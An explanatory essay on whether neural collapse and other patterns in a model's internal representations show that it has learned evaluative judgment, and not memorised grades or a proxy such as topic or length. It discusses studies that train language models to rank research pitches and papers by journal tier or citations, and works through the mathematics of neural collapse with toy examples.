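# Whether neural collapse and representation geometry show that a model has learned evaluative judgment

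## The question and the background it needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into a list of numbers, then transforms that list repeatedly to produce an output. Training often leaves these lists in a regular arrangement, with those for inputs of the same kind close together and those for different kinds far apart. Some networks learn to separate strong essays from weak ones, or helpful answers from useless ones. The question is whether the arrangement in such a network is evidence of evaluative judgment, meaning the ability to tell better from worse in new cases by features that bear on quality. The network might instead have memorized the grades of its training examples, or learned to use a cue, such as length, that happens to go with good grades.

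### A model that sorts short texts

Suppose a developer trains a small model only to sort short texts into good and bad. A person labels each text, and the developer sets some of the labelled texts aside as held-out data. During training, the model processes the remaining texts many times, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) to move its answers closer to the labels. Because the model never trains on the held-out data, its score on that data gives some idea of how it will do with new texts.

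Each step of the computation is a layer, and the list of numbers that a layer produces for a text is the text's representation at that layer, which many papers call a hidden state. A list of two numbers fixes a point on a sheet of paper and a list of three fixes a point in a room. A list of 4,000 fixes a point in a space that nobody can picture, but distances and angles there obey the same formulas. Large language models use thousands of numbers. The toy model's last layer produces two, with these invented values:

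| Text | Label | Representation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | (2, 1) | 2 |
| B | good | (4, 3) | 4 |
| C | bad | (−2, −1) | −2 |
| D | bad | (−4, −3) | −4 |
| E (held out) | bad | (1, −2) | 1 |

The score comes from the readout, the last step of the model. A linear readout multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds the results, sometimes along with a constant. Here the weights are 1 and 0, so the score is the first number. The model labels a text "good" when the score is above zero. It classifies all four training texts correctly and the held-out text incorrectly.

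A class mean is the average representation of the examples that share a label. It is (3, 2) for the good training texts and (−3, −2) for the bad ones. Text E is 4 units from the bad mean and about 4.5 from the good one, so a rule that picked the nearest class mean would have classified E correctly. The readout misclassified E because it gives no weight to the second number.

Representation geometry describes how the points representing many inputs are arranged, including the distances and angles between them, their spread around their class means, and the number of independent directions they fill. The best-known pattern is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported in image classifiers. Late in training, the points in each class gather at their class mean and the readout lines up with the means. The classifier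 then comes to approximate the nearest-mean rule, which is part of the definition given in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024).

We should expect some geometry in any successful classifier, because a linear readout can only divide the space with a flat boundary. It classifies texts correctly only if the earlier layers place good texts on one side and bad texts on the other, whatever features of the texts they use to do so.

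### Why outputs may not be enough

The easiest way to find out what a model has learned is to look at its answers, but its answers on the training examples are very weak evidence. In an experiment described in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the labels in image collections with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On held-out images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, their error was 90%, the rate expected from guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the result, points out that training error is low with both real and random labels, while test error is low only with real ones.

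Held-out data expose pure memorisation without examining the model's internals. They are much worse at exposing a proxy, a feature that correlates with quality in the data but is not quality itself. Held-out texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so if the good texts are longer in one set, they will be longer in the other.

A full-scale counterpart of the toy model shows the difficulty. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to sort short research pitches into four tiers, labeling each pitch by the standing of the journal that published the article. On 120 held-out pitches in management, where guessing would score 25%, their four models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. Majority votes by panels of editors and editorial board members were correct on 41.6% of the pitches where the vote was not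 tied.

To test whether the models had learned judgment or surface matching, the researchers shortened the pitches, removing much of the theoretical framing and the language about contributions. A model built on GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while one built on the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had scored slightly higher on the ordinary held-out test, which gave no indication that it relied much more on the form of the input.

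Gong and colleagues also tested a task that was absent from training, the direct comparison of two pitches. The GPT-4.1 model's score rose from 76.0% before training to 84.3% after it, which is decent evidence that it learned an ordering and not just four labels. Their argument that surface cues alone don't give away the tier is weaker. They point out that the same models scored near chance before training, but a model that has never seen the labels has had no chance to learn which cues go with which tier, and training would teach it that. All their evidence comes from outputs, and they acknowledge that journal standing is a proxy for a field's evaluation, not a measure of objective merit.

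In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behavioural testing could not settle such a question, even in principle, because two systems could match in everything they do and would do and still differ in the processing behind it. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up its replies in an enormous stored table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. If that reply is right, a good enough behavioural test exists. But no one could run a text model on every possible text, so looking inside the model could be useful either way.

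*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a small, real counterpart to Block's pair of systems. It studies networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so one finished image shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers compared a network from an open-ended evolutionary search with one conventionally trained to reproduce the same image, a skull. The two networks produced matching pictures but had radically different internal representations. When the researchers varied individual weights, networks of the evolved kind were much better at changing one underlying feature of a picture while keeping its other regularities. The internal difference therefore had consequences that the original outputs did not reveal. These are tiny networks that draw one picture each, and how far the result applies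 to language models is an open question.

Two studies look for signs of memorisation in a model's representations. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) proposes that a language model's representations first have a global structure that supports inferences about new cases. Later in learning, this structure breaks down, only the positions of individual training points remain meaningful, and the model falls back on memorised examples. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B was trained on worked solutions and tested on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while a hidden-state measure of reasoning fell steadily, which the paper interprets as consistent with greater reliance on memorised patterns. The result is also consistent with the model simply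 becoming quicker at these problems. Its answers did get shorter, though more gradually than the measure fell.

### The argument in four premises

The case for reading judgment off geometry goes as follows:

1. Training on graded examples gives the model's representations a definite geometry.
2. That geometry would not arise if the model had only memorised the grades.
3. What the geometry separates is quality, and not a proxy for quality.
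4. The model uses the geometry when it judges.

If all four hold, the geometry is good evidence that the model has learned evaluative judgment.

This argument is a reconstruction from several literatures, and no single author seems to have published all of it. The second premise appears mostly as a background assumption. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) observes that a link between neural collapse and success on new data is implicit in many of the papers that followed the original discovery, and then argues against that link.

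The closest philosophical argument is in Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue from directions in a model's representation space to a form of conceptual understanding, though they discuss understanding in general, not the grading of quality. Their main example is a direction that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and it was most strongly active only when the bridge was present. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a direction could correlate this specifically with the bridge and still not represent it. They are persuaded by the direction's effects on the model. When the researchers forced its activity to ten times its normal maximum, a kind of intervention called steering, the model produced text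 claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

For a model that grades, premise 3 requires showing that a direction responds to the right thing, and premise 4 requires showing that it has effects. Premise 3 is harder to establish for quality than for bridges, because anyone can check whether a text mentions a bridge, but the only available record of a text's quality is often the set of grades whose meaning is in doubt.

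The toy model shows how the premises can fail separately. Suppose texts A and B are good and long, while C and D are bad and short. The two classes would be clearly separated and the readout would use the separation, but the model might be sorting by length, in which case only premise 3 would fail. Now suppose the second number in each representation tracks quality. A probe, which is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's representations, could use that number to sort all five texts correctly. But the model would give the same answers if every second number were zero, so premise 4 would fail because the model doesn't use the information about quality in its representations.

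### How much a finding counts

Hardly any finding about geometry will prove or refute these premises outright, so it helps to have a standard for partial evidence. A finding supports judgment only as far as it is likelier under judgment than under the rival explanations. Statisticians and philosophers call the comparative principle behind this the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* discusses it along with likelihoodism, the view that evidence should only ever be weighed by such comparisons. For two hypotheses, the arithmetic is:

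odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding if judgment) ÷ P(finding if memorisation)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with even odds between judgment and memorisation. A certain pattern has a probability of 0.9 if the model judges and 0.3 if it has memorised. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so observing the pattern moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of judgment and raises its probability from 50% to 75%. If the investigator instead observes a pattern with a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the investigator should stay at 50%, however regular the pattern is.

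The result also depends on the starting probability. An investigator who initially gave judgment only a 10% chance would end at 25% after the first pattern. A finding can also favour judgment over one rival explanation but not over another. If judgment, memorisation and reliance on a proxy each start at one third, and the pattern has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 under those explanations, memorisation falls to about 14% while judgment and the proxy each rise to about 43%.

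An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several findings only if the findings are independent. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 3, would take even odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But the components of neural collapse tend to appear together, so someone who has already seen examples gather at their class means learns less from also seeing the readout line up with those means.

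Not everyone accepts the law as an account of evidence, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) argues against it. But one part of the law is hard to dispute: if a result is equally probable under two hypotheses, it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in interpretability research. It studied sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break a model's representations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model writes a description of each component, and a test scores how well the description predicts where the component is active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained language models from the Pythia family and for versions with random weights, so a high score alone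 does not show that a model has learned meaningful features. The gap was wider in the smallest models and narrower in large ones. A control that fed the model fresh noise for every word scored near chance, which suggests that the higher scores were not just chance, but much of what the test measured did not require training.

In the same experiments, Heap and colleagues also counted how many different words, or pieces of words, activated each component. In the trained models, components became less tied to single words in later layers, but in the random models they did not. The count therefore gave some evidence about whether training had built anything complex, whereas the interpretability score, with a likelihood ratio near 1, gave almost none.

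These probabilities are not known in advance, but experiments can estimate some of them. An investigator can train the same network on random labels to estimate how often a pattern appears under memorisation, and on labels based only on text length to estimate how often it appears when the model has learned a proxy. The probability under judgment is harder to estimate because that requires models already known to judge, and so some account of what would count as judging.

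## What it means to have learned evaluative judgment

The term "evaluative judgment" comes from research on higher education, where teachers want students to be able to tell whether an essay or a lab report is good before somebody grades it. Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues (2018), in *Developing evaluative judgement*, define it as the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and other people's. Tai, in *Evaluative judgement and peer assessment*, adds that it requires both understanding quality and being able to apply that understanding. Tai also takes up David Boud's older idea that students should learn to judge their performance in future situations where nobody formally assesses it.

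Evaluative judgment in this sense doesn't require the judge to explain the verdict. In *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024) describe novices as working through set criteria one by one, while experts tend to form an overall impression that they can't fully break down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, because people know more than they can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins extended the idea to groups. Gong and colleagues, whose models sort research pitches by journal tier, apply his notion of collective tacit knowledge to standards that an institution applies reliably although no member can fully spell them out. It would be unfair to require a model to state its rule when experts can't state theirs.

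Bearman and colleagues also call evaluative judgment uniquely human, because people decide what counts as quality. People do seem to set the standard, but applying a standard doesn't require having set it. A building inspector, for example, works from a code that other people wrote and can apply it well or badly. Telling better from worse in new cases, by features that bear on quality, requires only the ability to apply a standard.

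### Recall, cues, prediction and caring

A wine merchant who has memorised the published score of every bottle in the shop, but cannot score an unlabelled glass, is recalling scores rather than judging wine. The line between recall and judgment is not always sharp, because people also learn to judge from remembered examples, such as the old essays that teachers hand out. An examiner who grades a new essay by thinking of the old one it most resembles is judging if the resemblance is in how well the essays argue, but not if it is in their topic, such as the French Revolution.

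A critic could predict a literary prize perfectly every year by looking only at the publisher. Past results would not reveal this, but changing the publisher's name on the cover would change the prediction even if the text stayed the same. The publisher's editors may have excellent judgment, and the critic benefits from it without having any. Whether a feature is a surface cue depends on the task, since length is a poor guide to the quality of a novel but a fair guide to the quality of a telegram.

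Predicting a jury's verdicts can require judgment. To predict what a panel of good mathematicians will say about a new proof, for example, a bookmaker may have to check the proof. But prediction and judgment differ when the panel errs. If a jury overrates famous authors, a good bookmaker will account for that bias in predicting the winner, while a good judge will assess the books without it. A person who is both can say that one book will win and another is better, but a model with a single output can't express that difference. Bearman and colleagues treat quality as socially constituted, which brings it closer to what a community says, but the two can still differ because a tired panel can misapply its own community's standards.

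Evaluative judgment is an ability, which is different from caring about the result. An art dealer may know which paintings are bad and sell them anyway, and a parent may care a great deal about a school play without being able to judge it. Whether a model cares if good work succeeds is therefore a separate question from whether it has learned evaluative judgment.

### Six behavioural marks

The definition and these cases suggest six things to look for in a model's answers.

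| Mark | How to test it | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases | Use works absent from training | Recall |
| Stable verdicts | Change something irrelevant, such as the publisher's name | Surface cue |
| Changed verdicts | Put a serious flaw into a good work | Surface cue |
| Correct ordering | Ask which of two works is better | Memorised labels |
| Calibrated confidence | Compare confidence with the share of correct answers | Indiscriminate guessing |
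| Transfer | Use a new format or a neighbouring field | Cue specific to one format or field |

Someone with evaluative judgment can lack some of these marks. Transfer is the weakest requirement, since Tai holds that evaluative judgment depends on discipline and context. A civil engineer who is very good at assessing concrete may have little idea what makes a good poem. And a model that predicts a biased panel's judgments could show every mark if the tester takes the right answers from that panel.

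### The marks applied to journal tiers

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a version of the study by Gong and colleagues, covers eight social sciences. In management, members of the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and recognised rankings. A language model then condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on 2,094 to 5,593 labelled pitches per field. Each test set contained equal numbers of pitches from the four tiers, so chance accuracy was 25%.

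The models succeed on new cases, and recall can't explain this because all the test articles appeared after June 2025. The fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions in all 24 combinations of model and field. The best score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

In management, the best model beat the expert vote by 59.2% to 41.6%, but the comparison was lopsided. The model had trained on 4,479 examples of where the boundaries between tiers fall, while the experts worked from written criteria, with an average of about three experts per pitch. The experts' exact labels agreed at close to the chance rate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.047, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher on a measure that gave credit for near misses (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.307). The experts apparently shared a rough sense of which pitches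 were better but put the boundaries between tiers in different places.

Language models without fine-tuning show a similar pattern. Eleven leading models that the researchers tested in March 2026 averaged 31.1% on the management pitches, and six of them never used the label "limited". GPT-5.5, tested in May, scored 27.1%. Yet when asked which of two pitches was better, where guessing scores 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 passes the test of correct ordering, but it had most of that ability before fine-tuning, which raised its score from 76.0% to 84.3%. Much of what fine-tuning added was probably knowledge of the grading scale.

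The evidence on stable verdicts is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano's fall from 57.5% to 33.3% on shortened pitches may reflect dependence on surface form or the loss of relevant information. The shortening removed theoretical framing and detail about methods, which may bear on quality, and a human expert with less information would do worse too. A cleaner test would reword a pitch and keep its content. The study also did not test whether planting a flaw in a good pitch changes the verdict.

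The tiers also differ in topic, which is a more specific reason to suspect a proxy. In economics, the exceptional tier consists of five general journals. The limited tier includes *Agricultural Economics*, the *Journal of Cultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*, and the fair tier includes journals of health economics, economic history and population economics. A model could learn that pitches about farming are "limited" without assessing the ideas in them. The best economics model was right 97.4% of the time when it answered "fair" and 90.9% when it answered "limited", compared with 63.9% for "exceptional" and 47.6% for "strong". This is roughly what one would expect from a model that infers the journal from the topic, although the strong tier also includes specialist journals.

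Gong and colleagues noticed this danger in another setting. One of their prompts for untrained models described each tier by well-known journal lists. The models often listed journals in their reasoning, then matched the pitch to a group of journals by style and topic. The researchers considered this a leak and left the prompt out of their main comparison. But fine-tuning on tier labels could teach a model to do the same matching without ever mentioning a journal, and it would then judge like the critic who goes by publisher.

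The 85.5% score in psychology is suspiciously high for a judgment based on one paragraph about an idea, and the reason for suspicion is related. Two of the four journals in psychology's exceptional tier publish mostly reviews of earlier research, as Gong and colleagues note, and a pitch for a review may be easy to recognise whatever its merit. They also point out that even a perfect judge of ideas would not reproduce the tiers exactly, because publication also depends on execution, writing, the choice of reviewers and editors' discretion. They suggest that psychology's standardised conventions raise the maximum score a judge could reach in that field.

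Transfer across fields is weak. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned only on management, averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, and the three smaller models averaged between 32.4% and 33.3%. In psychology, GPT-4.1 scored 43.5%, about half of what a model trained on psychology achieved. Real judges' skill may not transfer either, as with Tai's engineer. But management and psychology are much closer than concrete and poetry (one of the six exceptional management journals is the *Journal of Applied Psychology*), so a model that could judge quality well in one should probably have done better in the other.

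### The claim about internal structure

Gong and colleagues claim not only that their models predict tiers, but also that the learned signal has "the internal structure of genuine evaluative judgment rather than surface pattern matching". Their evidence comes only from outputs, so their argument does not use the geometry that four-tier training should produce.

Their main evidence is calibrated confidence. In all 24 combinations, the models were more confident on average when right than when wrong. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, they averaged 94.6% correct. This shows that the models distinguish easy cases from hard ones. But a model that matched topics to journals would also do this, because it would be sure about a pitch on farm prices and unsure about one that could appear in any journal. The likelihood ratio is therefore near 1, so calibration hardly helps to tell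 whether a model learned judgment or a proxy.

Calibration is also uneven. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, so 0 is ideal. Qwen3-4B had the highest score in management but also the worst calibration error of all 24 combinations, at 0.358. GPT-4.1-nano scored slightly lower in management, but its error was only 0.096.

The pairwise comparisons are better evidence, but they are much stronger evidence against recall than against a proxy, because any cue that ranks pitches by tier will also rank pairs of pitches.

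The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a version that reasoned in words before choosing a tier. It scored 40.3%, below every model that learned directly from labelled examples. They take this as a sign that the judgment is tacit. The judgment could be tacit, but a model might be equally unable to put a surface cue into words, and a different training set-up might have closed the gap. All three findings are consistent with genuine judgment, but none would be much less likely if the models had instead learned which topics and styles go with which journals.

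### Citations instead of journals

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, train on a different record. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they define the impact of a paper p by its expected citations:

I(p) = lim (N→∞) Σ (t = 1 to N) E[cₜ(p)]

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. Paper a counts as better than paper b if I(a) > I(b), and a model's judgment is the share of pairs it orders correctly. This definition assigns no merit to a paper that will never be cited, however good it is.

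Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, gave a model the titles and abstracts, and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. In testing, the model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 held-out pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

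This study does better than the journal study on some of the marks. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. Training also improved the two Qwen3 models' scores by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on pairs linked to the same faculty member and pairs matched closely by topic, which counts against the simplest proxies. Training the larger model only on computer science still raised its physics score from 64.4% to 70.9%, though training on all fields raised it to 81.2%.

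On pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, the citation-trained model picked the one with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. Reviewers score papers long before most citations arrive, and review scores and citation counts have different flaws. A cue that helps predict only citations would not have produced this gain, but one that appeals to both reviewers and citing authors could have, such as a fashionable method or a confident abstract.

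Even so, the model's task is like a bookmaker's: it is prompted to predict which paper has the higher citation count. In a sample answer, it uses publication dates and "citation momentum" as well as the papers' topics. Tong and colleagues appeal to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are a loose version of such a verdict, since anyone who publishes can cite a paper for any reason, including to disagree with it.

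Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and can't be seen by reviewers when they decide on a paper. They consider the journal's decision a better target. The decision is closer to an act of judgment, but they say it also reflects execution, writing and editorial discretion.

### Quality and the record of it

A journal tier and a citation count each record what people did with a paper, partly because it was good and partly for other reasons, so neither target is quality itself. Those other reasons can add luck or bias to the record, and the two affect a model differently. An editor who settles borderline cases by tossing a coin adds luck. Nothing in a text predicts the toss, so luck limits the score a model can reach but doesn't systematically mislead it, and its effect on training averages out with more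 data. An editor who favours a fashionable topic adds bias. The topic is visible in the text, so a model trained on this editor's decisions will learn the preference along with whatever it learns about quality, and will learn it more thoroughly with more data.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, show what can get into such a record. Their index of a paper's scientific value gives 29.5% of the weight to citations, 15.3% to the journal's prestige and 10.1% to the size and international spread of the team. A paper could rise on the index because it had more co-authors in more countries. In October 2026 they reported tests of ten language models against this index. The models generally did better with tools for searching databases of publications and citations, as one would expect when citations make up so much of the index.

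The same work suggests that citations and journal prestige differ a good deal. To set the weights, Gao and colleagues took 998 papers in quantum physics and tried to predict the prestige of each paper's journal from its citations and five other measures. Their model explained about 17% of the variance on test papers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. If citations and journal prestige each equal quality plus an independent error, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with quality. At least one of them would then correlate with quality at no more than about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41). This is a rough figure from one field and one statistical model, but two accurate measures of the same thing should predict each other much better.

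A record of what a community did can still be informative. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models reached only about 18% of the human level at matching those papers' ideas. This result measures how well models generate ideas, so it doesn't update the figures that Gong and colleagues collected between March and May. But in a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so in that sample, agreement with what the community did was associated with higher quality as experts saw it.

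Disagreement with the record is harder to interpret. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) presents eight models with 80 choices, each between a future direction that human authors proposed and a plausible alternative. Some preferences for the alternative recurred across models, and simple measures of similarity did not explain them. The models may share a bias, or those authors may have missed the better direction, and we can't tell which from the authors' choice alone.

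To tell whether a model has learned scientific quality or only the record of how papers were judged, an investigator needs cases where other evidence shows that the record is wrong. Examples include papers that leading journals rejected but the field later relied on, and celebrated findings that failed to replicate. A model that has learned only the record should tend to repeat these mistakes, but one that has learned quality should catch at least some of them. If researchers use labels from these records to find features inside a model that seem to track scientific quality, those features need the same test.

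## Neural collapse and why training produces it

Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho discovered neural collapse by continuing to train image classifiers that had already stopped making mistakes on their training images. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* describes 480 such networks, trained on seven standard datasets that range from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks come from three families of designs that had won image-recognition contests (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet).

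Training past zero error can still lower the loss, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.6 makes no errors, yet its average loss is 0.51. If training raises those probabilities to 0.99, the loss drops to 0.01 while the number of errors stays at zero.

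Papyan and colleagues call the period after a network stops making errors on its training data the terminal phase of training. In practice, they set its start at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because the datasets contain some wrong labels that a network may never fit. They trained most of the networks for 350 epochs (passes through the training data), and the networks' geometry kept becoming steadily more regular long after the terminal phase began.

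Accuracy on new images also rose during this phase in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet it fell for two of the three networks. The gains are weak evidence that collapse improves accuracy on new images, since longer training also changes other things about a network.

### Other meanings of "collapse"

Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, in which generative models get worse because they train on text or images that earlier models produced. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes the two and describes neural collapse as a regular and often beneficial arrangement inside classifiers.

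Representation collapse is easier to confuse with neural collapse. In self-supervised learning, a network trains without labels, for example by predicting the representation of one part of an input from another part. The network can reach zero loss by giving every input the same representation, which encodes nothing about the input, as *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the result as a failure in which distinct inputs become indistinguishable. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the representations fill fewer dimensions than the network has available. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports this in a network with 128-dimensional representations, even though its training method pushes the representations of different images apart.

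Neural collapse makes inputs within the same class indistinguishable and the differences between classes as clear as possible. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the representation keeps the class but loses most other information, including what one would need to reconstruct the image. In a fully collapsed model that grades essays as good or bad, a brilliant essay and a barely good one would have the same representation.

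### The four properties

Suppose there are K classes with n training examples each. Let h be an example's representation just before the readout, μ_k the mean of class k, and μ_G the global mean, which is the average of all the class means. Subtracting μ_G from each class mean gives the centred class means. Let M be the matrix that has these as its columns, and let W be the matrix of readout weights, with one row w_k for each class. With b_k as the constant that the readout adds for class k, neural collapse consists of four properties:

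| Property | Formula at full collapse | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) = 0 | Examples sit at their class mean |
| NC2, simplex | All ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ equal; every pairwise cosine of centred means = −1/(K−1) | Class means are equally long and equally spaced |
| NC3, alignment | Wᵀ/‖W‖ = M/‖M‖ | Readout weights point along the centred class means |
| NC4, nearest class mean | argmax_k (w_k·h + b_k) = argmin_k ‖h − μ_k‖ | The readout picks the class with the nearest mean |

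*Neural Collapse*, a review of the early theory (Kothapalli, 2022), gives the NC1 formula in this form. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. The dagger stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero, and tr sums the diagonal. In effect, NC1 divides the spread within classes by the spread between them in each direction where the class means differ, then adds the results and divides by K.

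The shape in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Up to rotation and scale, its points are the columns of √(K/(K−1)) (I − (1/K)11ᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. With two classes the means point in opposite directions, with three they are 120 degrees apart, and with four they form a tetrahedron with angles of about 109.5 degrees. The angle is about 96 degrees with ten classes and barely more than 90 degrees with 1,000. These are the largest angles possible when every pair of means is the same angle apart. A simplex of K points needs at least K − 1 dimensions, so a model with four grades needs only three dimensions.

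These four properties are far from four independent findings. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the representations satisfy NC1 and NC2, then the best readout for them, under two standard definitions of "best", satisfies NC3 and NC4. The last step of the proof is short. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_k − μ_G) + ‖μ_k − μ_G‖²

When ‖h − μ_k‖² is expanded around μ_G, the term ‖h − μ_G‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖μ_k − μ_G‖² if the centred means have equal length. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product (h − μ_G)·(μ_k − μ_G). A readout aligned with the means would choose the same class.

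### Three classes in the plane

Suppose a model sorts texts into classes A, B and C, with four training texts in each, and its last layer produces two numbers. In each class, one text lies to the right of the class mean, one to the left, one above and one below, all at the same distance. These invented values show the model soon after its last training error and again much later:

| | Before collapse | After collapse |
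|---|---|---|
| Mean of A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mean of B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Mean of C | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1.73) |
| Distance of texts from their mean | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Angles between means | 135°, 135°, 90° | 120°, 120°, 120° |
| NC1 | 0.083 | 0.0004 |

The global mean is (0, 0) before and after collapse, so the class means are already centred. Before collapse, the within-class variance is 0.125 in each coordinate, because two texts in each class differ from the class mean by 0.5 in that coordinate and the other two match it. The between-class variance is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2 horizontally and (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.667 vertically. The coordinates don't covary here, so we can divide the within-class variance by the between-class variance in each coordinate and add the results, which gives 0.125/2 + 0.125/0.667 = 0.25. Dividing by K = 3 gives 0.083.

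After collapse, the within-class variance is 0.00125 and the between-class variance is 2 in each coordinate, which gives an NC1 of about 0.0004. The class means now all have length 2, and the cosine between any two of them is −0.5. The model classified all twelve texts correctly before and after collapse, so counting training errors would not have revealed the change.

If the readout weights have also lined up with the means, both rules assign a new text at (0.5, 0.2) to A. Its products with the means of A, B and C are 1.0, −0.15 and −0.85, and its distances from them are 1.51, 2.14 and 2.44.

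### Why the simplex minimises the loss

The standard explanation of why training produces neural collapse leaves out nearly all of the network. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed a model in which training can move each example's representation anywhere, as though it were a weight. The reasoning is that a large enough network can turn any input into any representation, so the representations can be studied directly.

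Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include. Their model minimises

average cross-entropy loss + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

Here H contains the representations of all the training examples, b contains the readout's constants, and each λ sets the strength of a penalty. Informally, the argument goes as follows.

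If the readout is fixed, the problem of finding the point h that minimizes the sum of loss and penalty is the same for any two examples with the same label. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in h and the penalty on length is strictly convex, so this problem has only one solution. Both examples must therefore end up at the same point, which is NC1.

A class's score for an example depends on the product w_k·h, which for given lengths is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Any other arrangement has a larger penalty for the same score, which leads to NC3. The readout weights also have to sum to zero across the classes. Adding the same vector to every w_k raises all the scores of an example equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any shared part of the weights only adds to the penalty.

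We still need to explain the spacing between class means. Suppose a solution places class A further from B than from C. Since the classes are equally large, swapping their names gives an equally good solution. The loss and the smallest possible penalty are both convex functions of the scores, so the average of two equally good sets of scores is at least as good as either. Averaging the scores over every possible renaming therefore gives a solution that treats all pairs of classes alike. Its class means form a simplex, which is NC2.

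Zhu and colleagues proved that with balanced classes and at least K dimensions, every global minimum has this form. With more than K dimensions, they also proved that there are no other local minima in which training could get stuck. (The three-class example above has only two dimensions. The simplex fits, but the theorem doesn't cover it.)

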